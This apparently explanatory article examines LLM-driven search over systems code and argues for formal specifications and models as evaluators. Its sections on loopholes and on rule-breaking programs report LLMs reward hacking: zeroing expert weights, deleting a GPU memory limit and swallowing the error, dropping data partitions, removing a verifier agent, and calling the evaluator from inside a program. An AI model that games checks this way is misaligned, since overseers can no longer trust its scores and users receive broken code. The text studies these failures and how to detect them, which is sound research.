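# Formal specifications and models as evaluators for AI-optimised system code

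## AI search over system code and the evaluator that steers it

System code is software that lets other programs share machines and networks. A scheduler decides which job runs next, a load balancer spreads requests over servers, and a router picks a path for data. Engineers have traditionally improved such code by hand, designing an algorithm, measuring it and trying again. Several research groups now leave much of that cycle to large language models (LLMs). The models propose many versions of a piece of code, called candidates. A program called the evaluator checks whether each candidate is acceptable and scores how good it is, and the best candidates become the starting point for the next round. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this method AI-driven research for systems (ADRS).

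This kind of search can favour only what its evaluator rewards. In October 2025 Aleksey Charapko, a distributed systems researcher at the University of New Hampshire, argued that incomplete evaluators are likely to produce brittle systems, which work well under the conditions the evaluator scored but fail sharply under other valid conditions. He suggested that better specifications and models may be needed. A specification states precisely what a system must and must not do, separate from how it does it. It is formal if its language has an exact mathematical meaning, so that a tool can check it. A system model is a simplified description, executable or mathematical, of how a system behaves.

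### One round of the loop

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper Charapko was replying to, divides a systems-performance project into five stages: formulating the problem, building an evaluation framework, designing a solution, evaluating it, and writing it up. ADRS automates the design and evaluation of the solution. The 31 PhD students in the paper's survey spent about 40% of their time on those two stages.

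In each round, the prompt generator assembles the problem statement, some context (often the code of a simulator) and a few earlier candidates. The solution generator sends this prompt to one or more LLMs, which usually edit the code directly. The evaluator runs the new candidate on a fixed set of workloads (samples of the work the system has to process) and returns a score, sometimes with written comments from another LLM. Storage keeps the code, its outputs, its score and the feedback. The solution selector then picks some of the stored candidates for the next prompt. The loop stops when a candidate is good enough, the budget runs out, or the researcher ends it. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) describes the same five components applied to database code.

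The evaluator usually runs a simulator, which *SIRIS* (2026) defines as an executable model that estimates how a design performs under a specified workload. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for not using the real system: its codebase is often too large for an LLM's context window, and a simulation can be orders of magnitude faster.

People still choose the problem, write or adapt the evaluator, collect the workloads, supply a starting program and decide which existing algorithm the candidates have to beat. They can also watch the search and add hints to later prompts.

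### A job with a deadline

Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. On-demand instances cost the full price, and the customer keeps them for as long as the job needs. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a data analysis that needs 40 hours of computation and must finish within 60. At each moment the scheduling policy picks one of three actions: wait at no cost, run on a spot machine if one is available, or run on demand. Every move to a new machine causes a delay during which the job makes no progress.

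Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2024) designed policies for this problem by hand in *Can't Be Late*. To protect the deadline, one rule moves an idle job to an on-demand machine, and keeps it there, once *R* < *C* + 2*d*, where *R* is the time left, *C* is the computing time still needed and *d* is the changeover delay. The rule allows for two delays because moving to a spot machine takes one, and if the provider takes that machine back, starting on demand takes another. With a 15-minute delay, an idle job must switch to on-demand once its spare time, *R* − *C*, falls below 30 minutes.

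Their greedy policy uses spot machines whenever it can until this rule applies, then uses full-price machines to the end. A better policy, Uniform Progress, aims to spread the work evenly between the start and the deadline. After 30 hours, the 40-hour job should have done 20 hours of work. If the job is behind, it runs on whatever machine is available. If it is ahead and no spot machine is free, it can wait.

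*Let the Barbarians In*, a larger study from December by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), applied an ADRS framework called GEPA to the problem, with Uniform Progress as the baseline. The search started from the greedy policy and used a simulator from Wu and colleagues. The evaluator checked that each candidate ran and fitted the interface, tested it on a 30% sample of recorded spot availability, and reported its average cost saving over Uniform Progress, with statistics for each configuration. Any policy that missed a deadline was invalid, regardless of its cost.

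GEPA tests each candidate on a small batch and runs the full validation only if the batch shows an improvement. It draws parents from the candidates that no other candidate dominates across the individual validation cases, so a policy that does unusually well on some cases can become a parent even if its average isn't the best. Early candidates tracked recent spot availability and computed the spare time left. Later ones added a lock that, near the deadline, kept the job on an on-demand machine until spot availability had been steady for a while. The final policy also checked whether availability was rising or falling, and it could decline a spot machine that seemed unlikely to last, where Uniform Progress would take it and incur the changeover overhead. It saved 6% more than Uniform Progress on average and met every deadline in the evaluation. The search took about five hours and cost less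 than $30.

### The December results

The deadline problem was one of ten tasks. Cheng and colleagues tried three open-source frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, allowed 100 iterations per run and repeated each experiment three times. They summarise the results as follows:

| Task | Reported result | Search time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Repair score 11.8% better, confidence calibration 47.9% better | 8 hours, up to $15 |
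| Sending data between clouds (Cloudcast) | No improvement | 1 hour, up to $15 |
| Balancing parts of a language model over GPUs | Same balance, computed 13 times faster | 5 hours, up to $15 |
| Placing whole models on GPUs | 20.9% cheaper | 1 hour, up to $15 |
| Reordering tables for LLM queries | Similar cache hit rate, 3.9 times faster | 1 hour, up to $20 |
| Ordering database transactions in advance | 60% better than a greedy method | Under 2 hours, up to $20 |
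| Deadline jobs, one region | 7% higher savings on average, 16% at best | 5 hours, up to $30 |
| Deadline jobs, several regions | 26% cheaper than a one-region baseline | 3 hours, up to $25 |
| Improving a team of LLM agents | 7% better on a programming benchmark | Under 2 hours, up to $15 |
| Controlling congestion in a datacenter | Queues 49% shorter, similar throughput | 1 hour, up to $15 |

The times exclude preparing the prompt, the evaluator and the experiment, which typically took people a few hours to a few days.

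Cloudcast is the task on which the search failed to beat the human design. The program has to copy data from one cloud region to several others at the lowest transfer cost. The search found a strategy that sends the data once to a cheap intermediate region and copies it from there, which cut the cost by 31.1% compared with sending every copy separately. But the best combination of framework and model still averaged 690 on the cost measure, while the published human algorithm scored 626.

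Success also depended on the framework. On the one-region deadline task, only GEPA beat Uniform Progress, the human-designed policy, on average, and it did so with both models. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve produced policies that cost more than Uniform Progress on average.

The headline figures differ between parts of the paper. For the one-region deadline task, the summary table gives an average gain of 7% and a maximum of 16%, while the detailed case study gives 6% and 35%, and the introduction gives the 35% for the version with several regions. The speed-up in load balancing is 13-fold in some places and five-fold in another, and the gain in transaction ordering is 60% or 34%. The October paper also has the five-fold figure, so some of the mismatch probably comes from older text left in the revision. SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, a shorter account by the same authors for an association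 of operating-systems researchers, repeats both load-balancing figures. The evidence shows that cheap searches can match or beat published algorithms on several tasks, but it doesn't settle by how much. Later work also supports this finding. According to *AIChilles* (2026), a study of hidden weaknesses in programs found by such searches, a newer framework called AdaEvolve reports best scores 12% to 60% above human programs on four systems tasks.

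### Why performance looked easy to verify

The usual way to solve a problem with AI is to generate many answers and then check which ones work. Checking the answers is often harder than generating them. Cheng and colleagues argued in October that system performance is an exception, for four reasons.

Performance is measurable, so a solution can be verified by running the system on representative workloads and comparing it with a baseline. Changes made for speed also tend to preserve the system's correctness, or at least leave it easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. The code being changed is often short, and the researchers could read and understand the solutions in all their case studies. Simulators also let each trial use few resources, so a search can be practical even if it wastes many trials.

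These are reasonable arguments, but the first depends on somebody knowing which workloads are representative, and the second on somebody writing the easy check. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) points out that the group's own transaction-scheduling evaluator does not verify that a schedule covers the whole workload. Cheng and colleagues concede that faithful simulators of operating systems and databases are hard to build. Their December paper adds that ADRS suits isolated changes that can be evaluated reliably with few resources. Rewriting database queries is a poor fit for ADRS because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary queries are equivalent.

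Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, agreed entirely with the argument. In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Brooker (2025) expects AI to be most effective where reliable verifiers exist and testing to become the most important part of software engineering. He adds that academic and commercial systems have overfitted to standard benchmarks for decades, long before LLMs wrote any of the code. Murat Demirbas, who read the paper with Charapko, was more reserved. In his review of *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), he observed that the examples mostly have trivial correctness requirements and raise no concerns about concurrency, security or fault tolerance, and he called for richer evaluators and stronger specifications. The case studies therefore show that verification is easy mainly for problems where correctness is already simple.

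### Charapko's reply

In his reply, Charapko treats the evaluator as a declaration of what people want, and the search supplies the code to meet it. If the declaration has gaps, the search will exploit them, which he thinks will likely lead to brittleness. He suggests that better formal specifications and models may be needed as evaluators.

In the deadline job, if the evaluator scored only cost and did not reject late jobs, the best policy would be to wait forever, because waiting costs nothing. That hole is easy to notice. A subtler one would be a set of recordings in which spot machines always became available again within an hour. Wu and colleagues found real gaps of hours and even days, so a policy that relied on a quick return might leave too little time to finish the job, and its score would not show the problem.

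How much an evaluator can miss depends partly on the kind of check it performs. A test runs the code on chosen inputs and covers only those runs. A simulation runs the code inside a model of the system, which makes many more runs practical, but it covers only the workloads that someone replays and the behaviour that someone has modelled. Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a bounded model for one that violates a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, a concrete run that leads to the violation. A proof is a mathematical argument that a property holds in every case its assumptions allow, however large the case.

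In one-hour steps, a 60-hour window allows 2⁶⁰ patterns of spot availability, far more than any archive of recordings contains. A model checker can still cover them all for the greedy policy, because only a few facts matter at any moment: the hours elapsed, the work done, the type of machine in use, whether a spot machine is free and whether a changeover is under way. If a changeover takes one step, these facts combine into at most about 30,000 states. The policy that GEPA found would be harder to check because it also depends on past availability, so patterns that lead to the same progress no longer merge into one state. Wu and colleagues' reasoning about the two changeover delays is a small proof that covers jobs of any length. It assumes that on-demand machines are always available, though the same researchers note that some types do run out.

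Charapko's proposal depends on several assumptions. Gaps in evaluators have to produce brittle code often enough to matter. A specification or model has to be able to do an evaluator's job, which includes ranking acceptable candidates as well as rejecting bad ones. People have to be able to define correct behaviour and adequate speed, including speed under overload and in the worst case. They also have to know these requirements in advance, which is a problem if no evaluator can be complete. The model has to match the real system, whether a person or an AI writes the model. Formal methods also have to be practical for systems of realistic size.

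## Brittleness: how gaps in an evaluator end up in the code

Charapko starts from the claim that gaps in an evaluator produce brittle code, meaning code that fails sharply under valid conditions the evaluator didn't score. A condition is valid if the system should handle it, so a scheduler that misses an impossible deadline isn't brittle.

### Telling brittleness from other failures

The search nearly produced a brittle program for the deadline task with several cloud regions. According to Cheng and colleagues, between iterations 5 and 12 it tried policies that cut costs aggressively. These looked promising at first but built up delays that the job couldn't make up before its deadline. The evaluator's 106 recordings of spot availability exposed the problem, so the search dropped them. With milder recordings, these policies might have scored best.

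Overfitting means fitting code to the scoring workloads, so that it does worse on others. It can make the code brittle, but the loss in performance can also be mild. In the one-region deadline task, Cheng and colleagues varied how much detail the search received about each candidate's results. The best cost reduction was 7.7% when it received only the total cost, 13.0% with the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% with a full breakdown of every recording. They attribute the smaller reduction with the full breakdown to overfitting, though a long, cluttered prompt could have the same effect.

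They also report that scoring candidates on a single pattern of spot availability led to worse results on unseen workloads, and that a diverse set of recordings reduced the problem. The claim about a single pattern is plausible, but the appendix they cite doesn't support it. The appendix describes a different ablation (an experiment that removes or reduces one ingredient to see what it contributes), which put 30% of the recordings in a training set and 70% in a test set, then compared a search that used 3% of the training set with one that used all of it. The savings curves had similar shapes in both cases, and the greedy policy, Uniform Progress and the evolved policy ranked in the same order.

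Reward hacking means raising the score through a loophole in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. A program that does this fails even on the workloads used to score it, however high its score. For example, in the load-balancing task, the LLM achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the parts it was supposed to balance.

Some failures are ordinary bugs. For the congestion-control task, which runs in a network simulator, GPT-5 under ShinkaEvolve wrote complex C++ code that used entries after erasing them, followed invalid pointers and confused data types. Gemini's simpler code had none of these faults. Cheng and colleagues blame excessive length, although GPT-5's programs for this task were only 7% longer than Gemini's on average across the three frameworks. Such bugs don't raise the score, so selection doesn't favour them, and they survive only if the evaluator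 fails to trigger them. A loophole does raise the score, so later candidates will tend to keep it until somebody closes it.

### The loopholes in the December experiments

The load balancer works on a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The balancer copies the busiest experts and spreads the copies over GPUs so that no GPU is overloaded. With 97% of the experts at zero weight, the remaining 3% are easy to spread evenly. Cheng and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

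Two other exploits appeared when the LLM could rewrite a whole file instead of editing a marked part of it. In Prism, the task of placing whole language models on GPUs, the LLM deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. Checking the limit then caused an error, but the new program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, the LLM was supposed to improve only the function that finds paths through the network, but it produced a program that cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the partitions into which the task divides the data.

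The task of improving a team of LLM agents had two loopholes. Some candidates skipped one stage of the evaluation and got high scores without doing the full task. The second loophole was in the scoring formula, 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* was the number of failures that an automatic annotator found in the agents' teamwork. The original team succeeded on 40% of a set of programming tasks, and two evolved versions reached 47% and 53%. In a third search, the LLM could also change the number and types of agents, and it removed the agent that verified the work. This left no verification failures to count, but the team's success rate fell to 30%.

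Cheng and colleagues found that full rewrites made reward hacking both more frequent and more subtle, so they recommend starting with limited edits. Limited edits protect a memory limit that lies outside the editable code, but they don't help with loopholes inside that code.

The researchers noticed all of these exploits themselves, and a 90% cut in cost looks suspicious. A short correctness property would have excluded several of them. The experiments don't show how common such exploits are. Cheng and colleagues list overfitting and reward hacking among the failure patterns in 420 search traces that an LLM judged, but they don't report how often either occurred.

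### When the fast path gets faster

An evaluator can also mislead a search even when every candidate is correct and every measurement is accurate. Charapko is concerned about systems that have a fast path for common requests and a slow path for unusual ones. For example, a read takes the fast path if its data is in memory and the slow path if it has to go to disk. Typical workloads contain few slow requests, so a search can improve average performance by speeding up the fast path, even if the slow path gets worse.

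To see how this could make a system brittle, suppose one worker handles requests one at a time. A fast request takes *f* milliseconds, a slow one takes *l*, and a share *s* of all requests is slow. The average time per request is (1 − *s*)*f* + *sl*, and the worker's capacity in requests per second is 1,000 divided by that average.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fast request | 1 ms | 0.5 ms |
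| Slow request | 20 ms | 25 ms |
| Capacity with 1% slow requests | 840 per second | 1,340 per second |
| Normal load | 600 per second | 950 per second |
| Capacity with 20% slow requests | 208 per second | 185 per second |
| Load divided by capacity with 20% slow | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Tuning raises normal capacity by 60%. The operators then send the worker more requests, keeping it about 71% busy, as before. Later, 20% of requests become slow, perhaps because a cache has lost its contents. Before tuning, this would have left the worker with 2.9 times as much work as it could handle. After tuning, it has 5.1 times as much, and the queue grows by about 765 requests a second instead of 392. If clients also resend requests that take too long, the overload can continue after its cause has gone.

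The tuned version is faster than the original whenever fewer than one request in 11 is slow, so an evaluator that tests only such workloads will always rank it higher.

Most of the extra danger comes from the higher load. If the operators had kept the load at 600 requests a second, the tuned worker would face a 3.2-fold overload, not much worse than before. If tuning had left the slow path at 20 milliseconds but the operators had still kept the worker 71% busy, the overload would be about 4.5-fold. An optimisation can therefore make a system more brittle without slowing any request, because people come to rely on the extra capacity. The same is true of hand-written optimisations.

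### Workloads on which evolved programs do worse

*AIChilles* looks for this kind of failure in real evolved programs. Its researchers, from the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University, built a tool that takes a human-written program and its evolved successor and searches for valid workloads on which the successor does worse. The tool counts four types of weakness:

- The evolved program crashes or returns an invalid result on a workload that the original handles.
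- It takes longer than the original by more than a chosen factor.
- It uses more memory than the original by more than a chosen factor.
- It returns a lower-quality solution.

The tool first works out which workloads are valid. It parses the evaluator's code to extract the parameters that describe a workload, and an LLM agent infers the allowed range of each parameter and any constraints between parameters. In Prism, for example, no model may be larger than the memory of one GPU. The tool then tries sample workloads on the original program. If the original program fails, the tool sends the error message back to the agent, which revises the ranges and constraints.

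Four agents then search separately, one for each type of weakness, because a single agent had tended to find one crash and then produce variations of it. Each agent changes an existing workload. The tool runs the evolved program on the new workload, records how often each line of code executes, and skips the workload if it has already explored that pattern. Otherwise it also runs the original program and compares the two. For each pattern, it keeps the workload with the biggest gap between the programs as a starting point for later changes.

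Many workloads can expose the same fault, so the tool groups them by the function that dominates the evolved program's run and counts each group as one weakness. An LLM writes an explanation of the cause, but the tool determines whether a weakness exists by running both programs.

The researchers tested 30 evolved programs from three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram, which divides a long search among agents with fresh contexts), two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five of the tasks in the December paper. For each combination, they took the program with the highest score, which is the one a user of these frameworks would adopt.

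The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 were excessive running time, 11 excessive memory use, seven correctness failures and six lower-quality solutions. All six Prism programs had at least one weakness. GPT-5 with AdaEvolve produced a transaction scheduler with nine weaknesses and a load balancer with none. Engram's programs had fewer weaknesses than those from the other two frameworks, and none involved memory or solution quality. In transaction scheduling, Engram's program stayed closer to the human design, whereas AdaEvolve's replaced the whole logic.

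One of the crashes came from a shortcut in load balancing. The original program adds copies of experts one at a time, recalculating before each addition which expert has the highest load per copy. The version by Claude Opus 4.6 and AdaEvolve saves time by choosing up to 20 experts at once from a single ranking. On a workload with eight experts and 288 copies, the ranking had only eight entries, but the loop still tried to read 20 and the program crashed. The ranking also goes out of date as soon as the program adds the first copy, so a very busy expert can get too few copies. On new workloads, the new version's balance fell further behind the original's as the number of experts or layers grew.

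The study uses growth rates to show how large the resource problems are. The original transaction scheduler extends one schedule at a time, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of transactions. In the version from Claude Opus 4.6 and AdaEvolve, memory use grows with the square of that number. The December evaluator used 500 transactions per workload. Raising that to 5,000 would increase the original's memory use about tenfold and the evolved program's about a hundredfold.

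In Prism, OpenEvolve's program checks all the other GPUs every time it considers one, so its running time grows with the square of the number of GPUs, while the original's grows linearly. Engram's Prism program replaced 45 lines with 456. It tries many placements and repairs each one with a local search, and according to the study, it could finish after demand has already changed.

Ordinary testing would have missed many of these weaknesses. Given the same workload parameters and six hours, random testing, two more systematic testing methods and a single LLM agent found no cases of lower solution quality. Such cases often require a particular combination of parameters, so changing one parameter at a time may not reveal them. In transaction scheduling, the tool found up to 12 running-time weaknesses, while none of the other methods found more than three on any task. On Prism, the tool used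 only 2.4 hours of processor time and about $9 of LLM calls.

The researchers then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first added a warning about all four types to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they ran the tool inside the loop to attack each candidate for 100 iterations. If it found any weakness, the candidate scored −100 and the model received the failing workload as feedback. The table gives the scores and, in brackets, the weaknesses that remained after the warning.

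| Task | Human program | AdaEvolve | With a warning | With the tool in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 (correctness) | 627.1 |
| Balancing experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 (time) | 0.153 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 (time, quality) | 21.89 |
| Reordering tables | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 (correctness) | 0.712 |
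| Scheduling transactions | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 (time, memory) | 2,832 |

The warning failed on every task. With the tool in the loop, it could find no weaknesses in the final programs, but the improvement in transaction scheduling fell from about 50% to 4%, and the improvement in Prism disappeared. Table reordering kept about half its gain, and load balancing ended with a higher score than before.

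The penalty partly explains these losses, because it treats any regression on any valid workload as fatal, even if the candidate is much better elsewhere. The original program can't regress against itself, so it is always safe under this rule, and in Prism the search ended with the original's score. The experiment shows that a better evaluator can change which program wins, but not that robust programs must give up most of their gains, since a milder penalty might have kept more of them. The clean result is also limited because the same tool both trained and judged the final programs, and a different search might still find weaknesses in them.

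### Programs that broke the rules of the task

Another audit checked whether evolved code obeys its task's rules, which concerns reward hacking more than robustness. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran five automated research systems, including their own, on the same five tasks. Each system ran three times on each task with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run produced a program and a research paper, giving 75 pairs. Five LLM judges compared each program with the task's evaluator and rules, and human reviewers checked every case where at least three judges saw a violation.

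The audit flagged 11 of the 75 papers. Ten came from one system, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, whose programs imported the evaluator and called it repeatedly to tune their own settings. Meng and colleagues attribute most of these violations to a poor fit between the system and the tasks. In one stage, the system instructs its agents to test many parameter settings, and the starting code showed them how to import the evaluator. The researchers advise leaving this system out of comparisons, which leaves one violation among the remaining 60 papers.

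That figure is too low, because the judges missed cases that the researchers describe. In the table-reordering task, the program rearranges a table so that successive LLM prompts begin with the same text, which the LLM can then reuse from its cache. One exploit sorted the columns differently for different blocks of rows and then restored the original column names, which corrupted the table by leaving values under the wrong names. The evaluator checked the number of rows and the total number of characters, and neither had changed.

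Three systems arrived at this exploit independently. The judges caught it in AI-Researcher's program, but only two of the five saw it in DeepScientist's and only one in the program from Meng and colleagues' own system. Excluding AI Scientist-v2, three of the 12 programs for this task used the exploit. The sample is small, but the repetition suggests that the gap in the evaluator mattered more than the design of any one system.

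More search also led to more violations. Meng and colleagues' system explores several lines of work in parallel, and an agent can submit a limited number of versions to the evaluator at each step. In the table task, a later check flagged almost none of the steps for gaming the metric when the limit was four versions, but about 50% with eight and about 70% with 20. In Prism the share rose from zero to between 2% and 8%, as some programs raised their scores by failing on part of the test data. Adding more parallel lines, with four versions per step, produced fewer violations than letting each agent refine its work for longer. These results come from single runs, so the exact percentages could easily change, but they fit Charapko's expectation that a search will exploit a gap if it has enough attempts.

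### What the weaknesses mean in use

People exploit weak evaluators too. Brooker singles out TPC-C, a test for transaction-processing databases, among the benchmarks that systems overfit. He thinks it represents real workloads so badly that it is mostly meaningless. Finding weaknesses in evolved code therefore doesn't show that it has more of them than code people have tuned for the same score.

*AIChilles* can't settle that comparison because it looks only for workloads on which the evolved program does worse than the original. Two different programs will often each do better on some workloads, so a search in the other direction would probably find weaknesses in the human programs too. Several of the originals are also short greedy methods, which have few complicated ways to fail. A fairer test would compare evolved programs with ones that engineers had tuned against the same evaluator for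 a similar length of time.

A regression under an artificial workload may not matter in practice. The load balancer crashed with eight experts and 288 copies, an average of 36 copies each, which is a configuration an operator might never choose. An LLM agent also inferred the limits on valid workloads. A successful run of the original program shows only that it can process a workload, not that anyone will need it to.

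Some of the running-time weaknesses are deliberate trade-offs. When the December search scheduled transactions in advance, it could use a slower algorithm than one that has to decide as transactions arrive. Cheng and colleagues report that their evolved scheduler's running time grows with the square of the number of transactions. A better schedule could be worth the wait for a database with time to plan each batch, but the delay would be a serious fault if the same program had to schedule short transactions as they arrived. A user needs to know which situation the evaluator assumed.

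However, 36 of the 49 weaknesses concern time or memory, and many of those get worse as the input grows. Clusters gain GPUs and databases gain transactions in normal use, so these weaknesses can appear without an unusual workload. An attacker could also choose a workload that triggers them. The researchers reported the results to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram, who acknowledged that stronger searches may exploit an evaluator more aggressively when it rewards only the benchmark score.

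Evolved code sometimes works on new data. The search for the one-region deadline policy used only a sample of the recordings, but the policy's reported savings and perfect deadline record come from the full set, which includes many recordings the search hadn't used. Those recordings came from the same collection, however, and may share its gaps.

Weaknesses are common among top-scoring programs when somebody looks for them, with 49 found across 30 programs and at least one in every Prism program. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a program is robust. These studies tested programs in simulators and benchmarks, not in production, so they don't show how often evolved code fails in use. The case for better evaluators is strongest where inputs will grow, conditions can change suddenly or an attacker can choose the workload.

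## What it takes for a specification or model to act as an evaluator

Running the AIChilles tool inside the search made the evaluator stricter and changed which programs won. Charapko suggests going further and using formal specifications and models as evaluators. A specification is only a description, but the search needs a program that can take each candidate and return useful information about it.

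The search is then a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise *J*(*c*) over all candidates *c* that satisfy *S*

*J*(*c*) is the measured performance of candidate *c*, and *S* is the specification. In the deadline job, *J* is the average cost saving, and *S* includes the requirement that the job finishes on time. The December evaluator already had this form, since one missed deadline made a policy invalid. But it checked deadlines only on recordings of spot availability, whereas a formal evaluator would check them for every availability pattern that *S* allows.

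Keeping *S* as a constraint prevents the search from trading correctness for speed. If the evaluator instead subtracted a fixed penalty for each late job, a policy could miss a few deadlines and still score highest by saving enough money on the other jobs.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, use the same form to speed up existing functions. An LLM agent looks for a replacement *f*′ that minimises the running time on a fixed workload, and it must prove that *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. The old function *f* is the specification, so nobody has to write one. STOKE applied the same idea before LLMs, searching for faster sequences of machine instructions. It uses tests to approximate equivalence during the search and validates the result afterwards.

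### Four roles in the search

An evaluator can help the search in four ways:

- As a gate, it rejects every candidate that violates the specification.
- As a source of counterexamples, it returns a failing run, which goes into the prompt for the next proposal.
- As a graded score, it ranks candidates, including those that aren't acceptable yet.
- As a predictor of performance, it estimates how fast or cheap a candidate would be in the real system.

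Few tools can fill all four roles. A proof checker is a strong gate but a poor source of counterexamples because, as Ye and colleagues note, a failed proof can mean that the program is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete. A model checker can both reject a design and show how it fails, within the bounds of the model. Neither tool normally measures speed.

Tests can also be used to accept or reject code, but they miss more errors. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation system had accepted. In another system, an apparent sixfold speed-up came from code that regenerated the test values instead of storing them.

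A formal checker sometimes reaches no verdict. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) asked GPT-5 to write small state machines from formal specifications. GPT-5 produced 361 candidates in one of the two output formats they tried. The model checker accepted 229 and found syntax errors in 51 and violations in 40. It timed out on the other 41, and did so again when the researchers gave it another ten minutes for each.

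A gate therefore needs a rule for undecided candidates. Rejecting them preserves the guarantee but favours programs simple enough to check, which may not be the fastest.

Checking correctness and predicting performance usually take separate tools. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), a study of small local rewrites in compiled code, describes one tool for each job in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Alive2 checks that a rewrite gives the same result on every input for which the original is defined and adds no new undefined behaviour. llvm-mca estimates how many cycles the new code needs on a particular CPU.

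A predictor can get the absolute numbers wrong and still rank candidates correctly. If a simulator underestimates every policy's cost by 10%, the cheapest policy still ranks first. But if it leaves out changeover delays, it will favour policies that switch machines too often. A longer search makes this second kind of error more dangerous, because it is more likely to find a candidate whose score benefits from the error.

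### Code, models and recorded runs

A verdict also depends on whether the checker examined the candidate's code, a model of the design, or recordings of what the code did.

A proof about the code still relies on the compiler and on any libraries or hardware that it takes for granted.

A model leaves out most of the code and keeps the decisions that matter. Engineers often write such models in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. Its model checker, TLC, can cover crashes and unusual message orders that are hard to produce in a test, and it can do so before any code exists.

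Checking recorded runs means comparing a log of the real program's actions with the specification. This gives evidence about the code itself, but only for the recorded runs.

Passing a model check is evidence about a candidate's code only if something links the model to the code. Suppose the evaluator contains a correct TLA+ model of a protocol, and the LLM rewrites the C++ program that is supposed to implement that protocol. TLC checks the same model in every round and returns the same pass, whatever the LLM has done to the program, so the result can't influence the search.

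For the check to distinguish between candidates, the model has to change with the code, or a tool has to compare the code's behaviour with the model. Another option is to enforce the model while the system runs. *TraceFix* (2026) does this for protocols that coordinate teams of LLM agents. An LLM writes the protocol, TLC supplies counterexamples for repairing it, and a monitor then blocks any operation the protocol doesn't allow. Without the monitor, the agents could ignore the protocol that TLC had checked.

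### One round on a leader election

For example, suppose three servers, A, B and C, have to elect a leader. Elections happen in numbered terms, each server can vote once per term, and a server needs two votes to win. In the original design, a server saves its vote to disk before it replies to a request. The specification contains a safety property, which is a statement that something bad never happens. Here, it states that no term ever has two leaders. The score is the time an election takes.

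The LLM proposes keeping the vote in memory and replying immediately. Elections get faster because servers don't have to wait for the disk, and the modified code passes every test in which no server crashes.

A small model is enough to check the idea. It covers one term, in which A and B both stand for election and vote for themselves. C holds the deciding vote and can crash once. The requests from A and B each have five possible stages: not sent, on the way to C, approved with the reply on the way back, successful, or refused. C remembers a vote for A, a vote for B or no vote, and it either has or hasn't crashed. That makes 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 150 combinations. The candidate can reach 52 of them, and two of those have two leaders. The shortest run to a violation takes seven steps:

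1. A asks C for its vote.
2. C votes for A and replies.
3. A receives the reply and becomes leader.
4. C crashes and restarts without any memory of its vote.
5. B, which hasn't heard about A's victory, asks C for its vote.
6. C votes for B and replies.
7. B receives the reply and becomes a second leader in the same term.

The evaluator rejects the candidate and adds this run to the next prompt. The run shows that C voted twice because it lost the record of its first vote, so the LLM restores the disk write. The repaired model has 32 reachable states, none with two leaders. The repair also removes the speed gain, so the search has to find another speedup, perhaps by saving the term number and the vote in one disk write instead of two.

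Stopping C from ever voting again after a restart would be a faster repair and would also pass. No term could then have two leaders, but if C crashed before voting, neither A nor B could win. Ruling this out requires a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. In this case, some server must eventually become leader as long as A and B stand for election and messages keep arriving. Similarly, a state machine that gets stuck can satisfy some specifications trivially, so Egolf and colleagues ran their model checker with an option that rules this out.

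The passing check covers three servers, one term and one crash of C, so it would miss a fault that takes two terms to appear. The real code could also send the vote to the operating system and reply before the data had reached the disk. A power cut would then bring back the fault that the model had excluded.

### Learning from counterexamples

Researchers used this pattern before LLMs could write code. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes a program and a second component looks for cases where the program violates the specification. *TraceFix* lists several tools that complete unfinished protocols this way, including Scythe, which works on TLA+.

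In classical versions, a counterexample becomes a constraint that every later proposal has to meet. An LLM given the counterexample in a prompt may still repeat the mistake. An evaluator can partly enforce the constraint by storing each counterexample and replaying it against new candidates. In the leader election, replaying the seven-step run would let the evaluator reject any other design in which C does not retain its vote. This takes much less computation than a full model check.

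Egolf and colleagues tested a checker as a gate without feedback. They gave Qwen, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the same prompt repeatedly until a candidate passed the checker or ten minutes ran out. They withheld feedback to measure what the LLM could do on its own. Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer. With its better output format, it solved 50 of 433 problems, one of them only after 135 attempts. A conventional synthesis tool, which builds the state machine from the specification by symbolic methods, solved 396. GPT-5 solved 229 with a single attempt at each. The experiment had no version with counterexamples in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how much they would have helped.

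The closest evidence from the systems experiments is the feedback test on the one-region deadline task. Showing the search the five worst scenarios helped it more than showing it the total cost alone or a full breakdown. Like a counterexample, each of those scenarios is a concrete case that the policy handles badly. The result supports returning a few informative failures, but it comes from one task.

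### A pass or fail gives little direction

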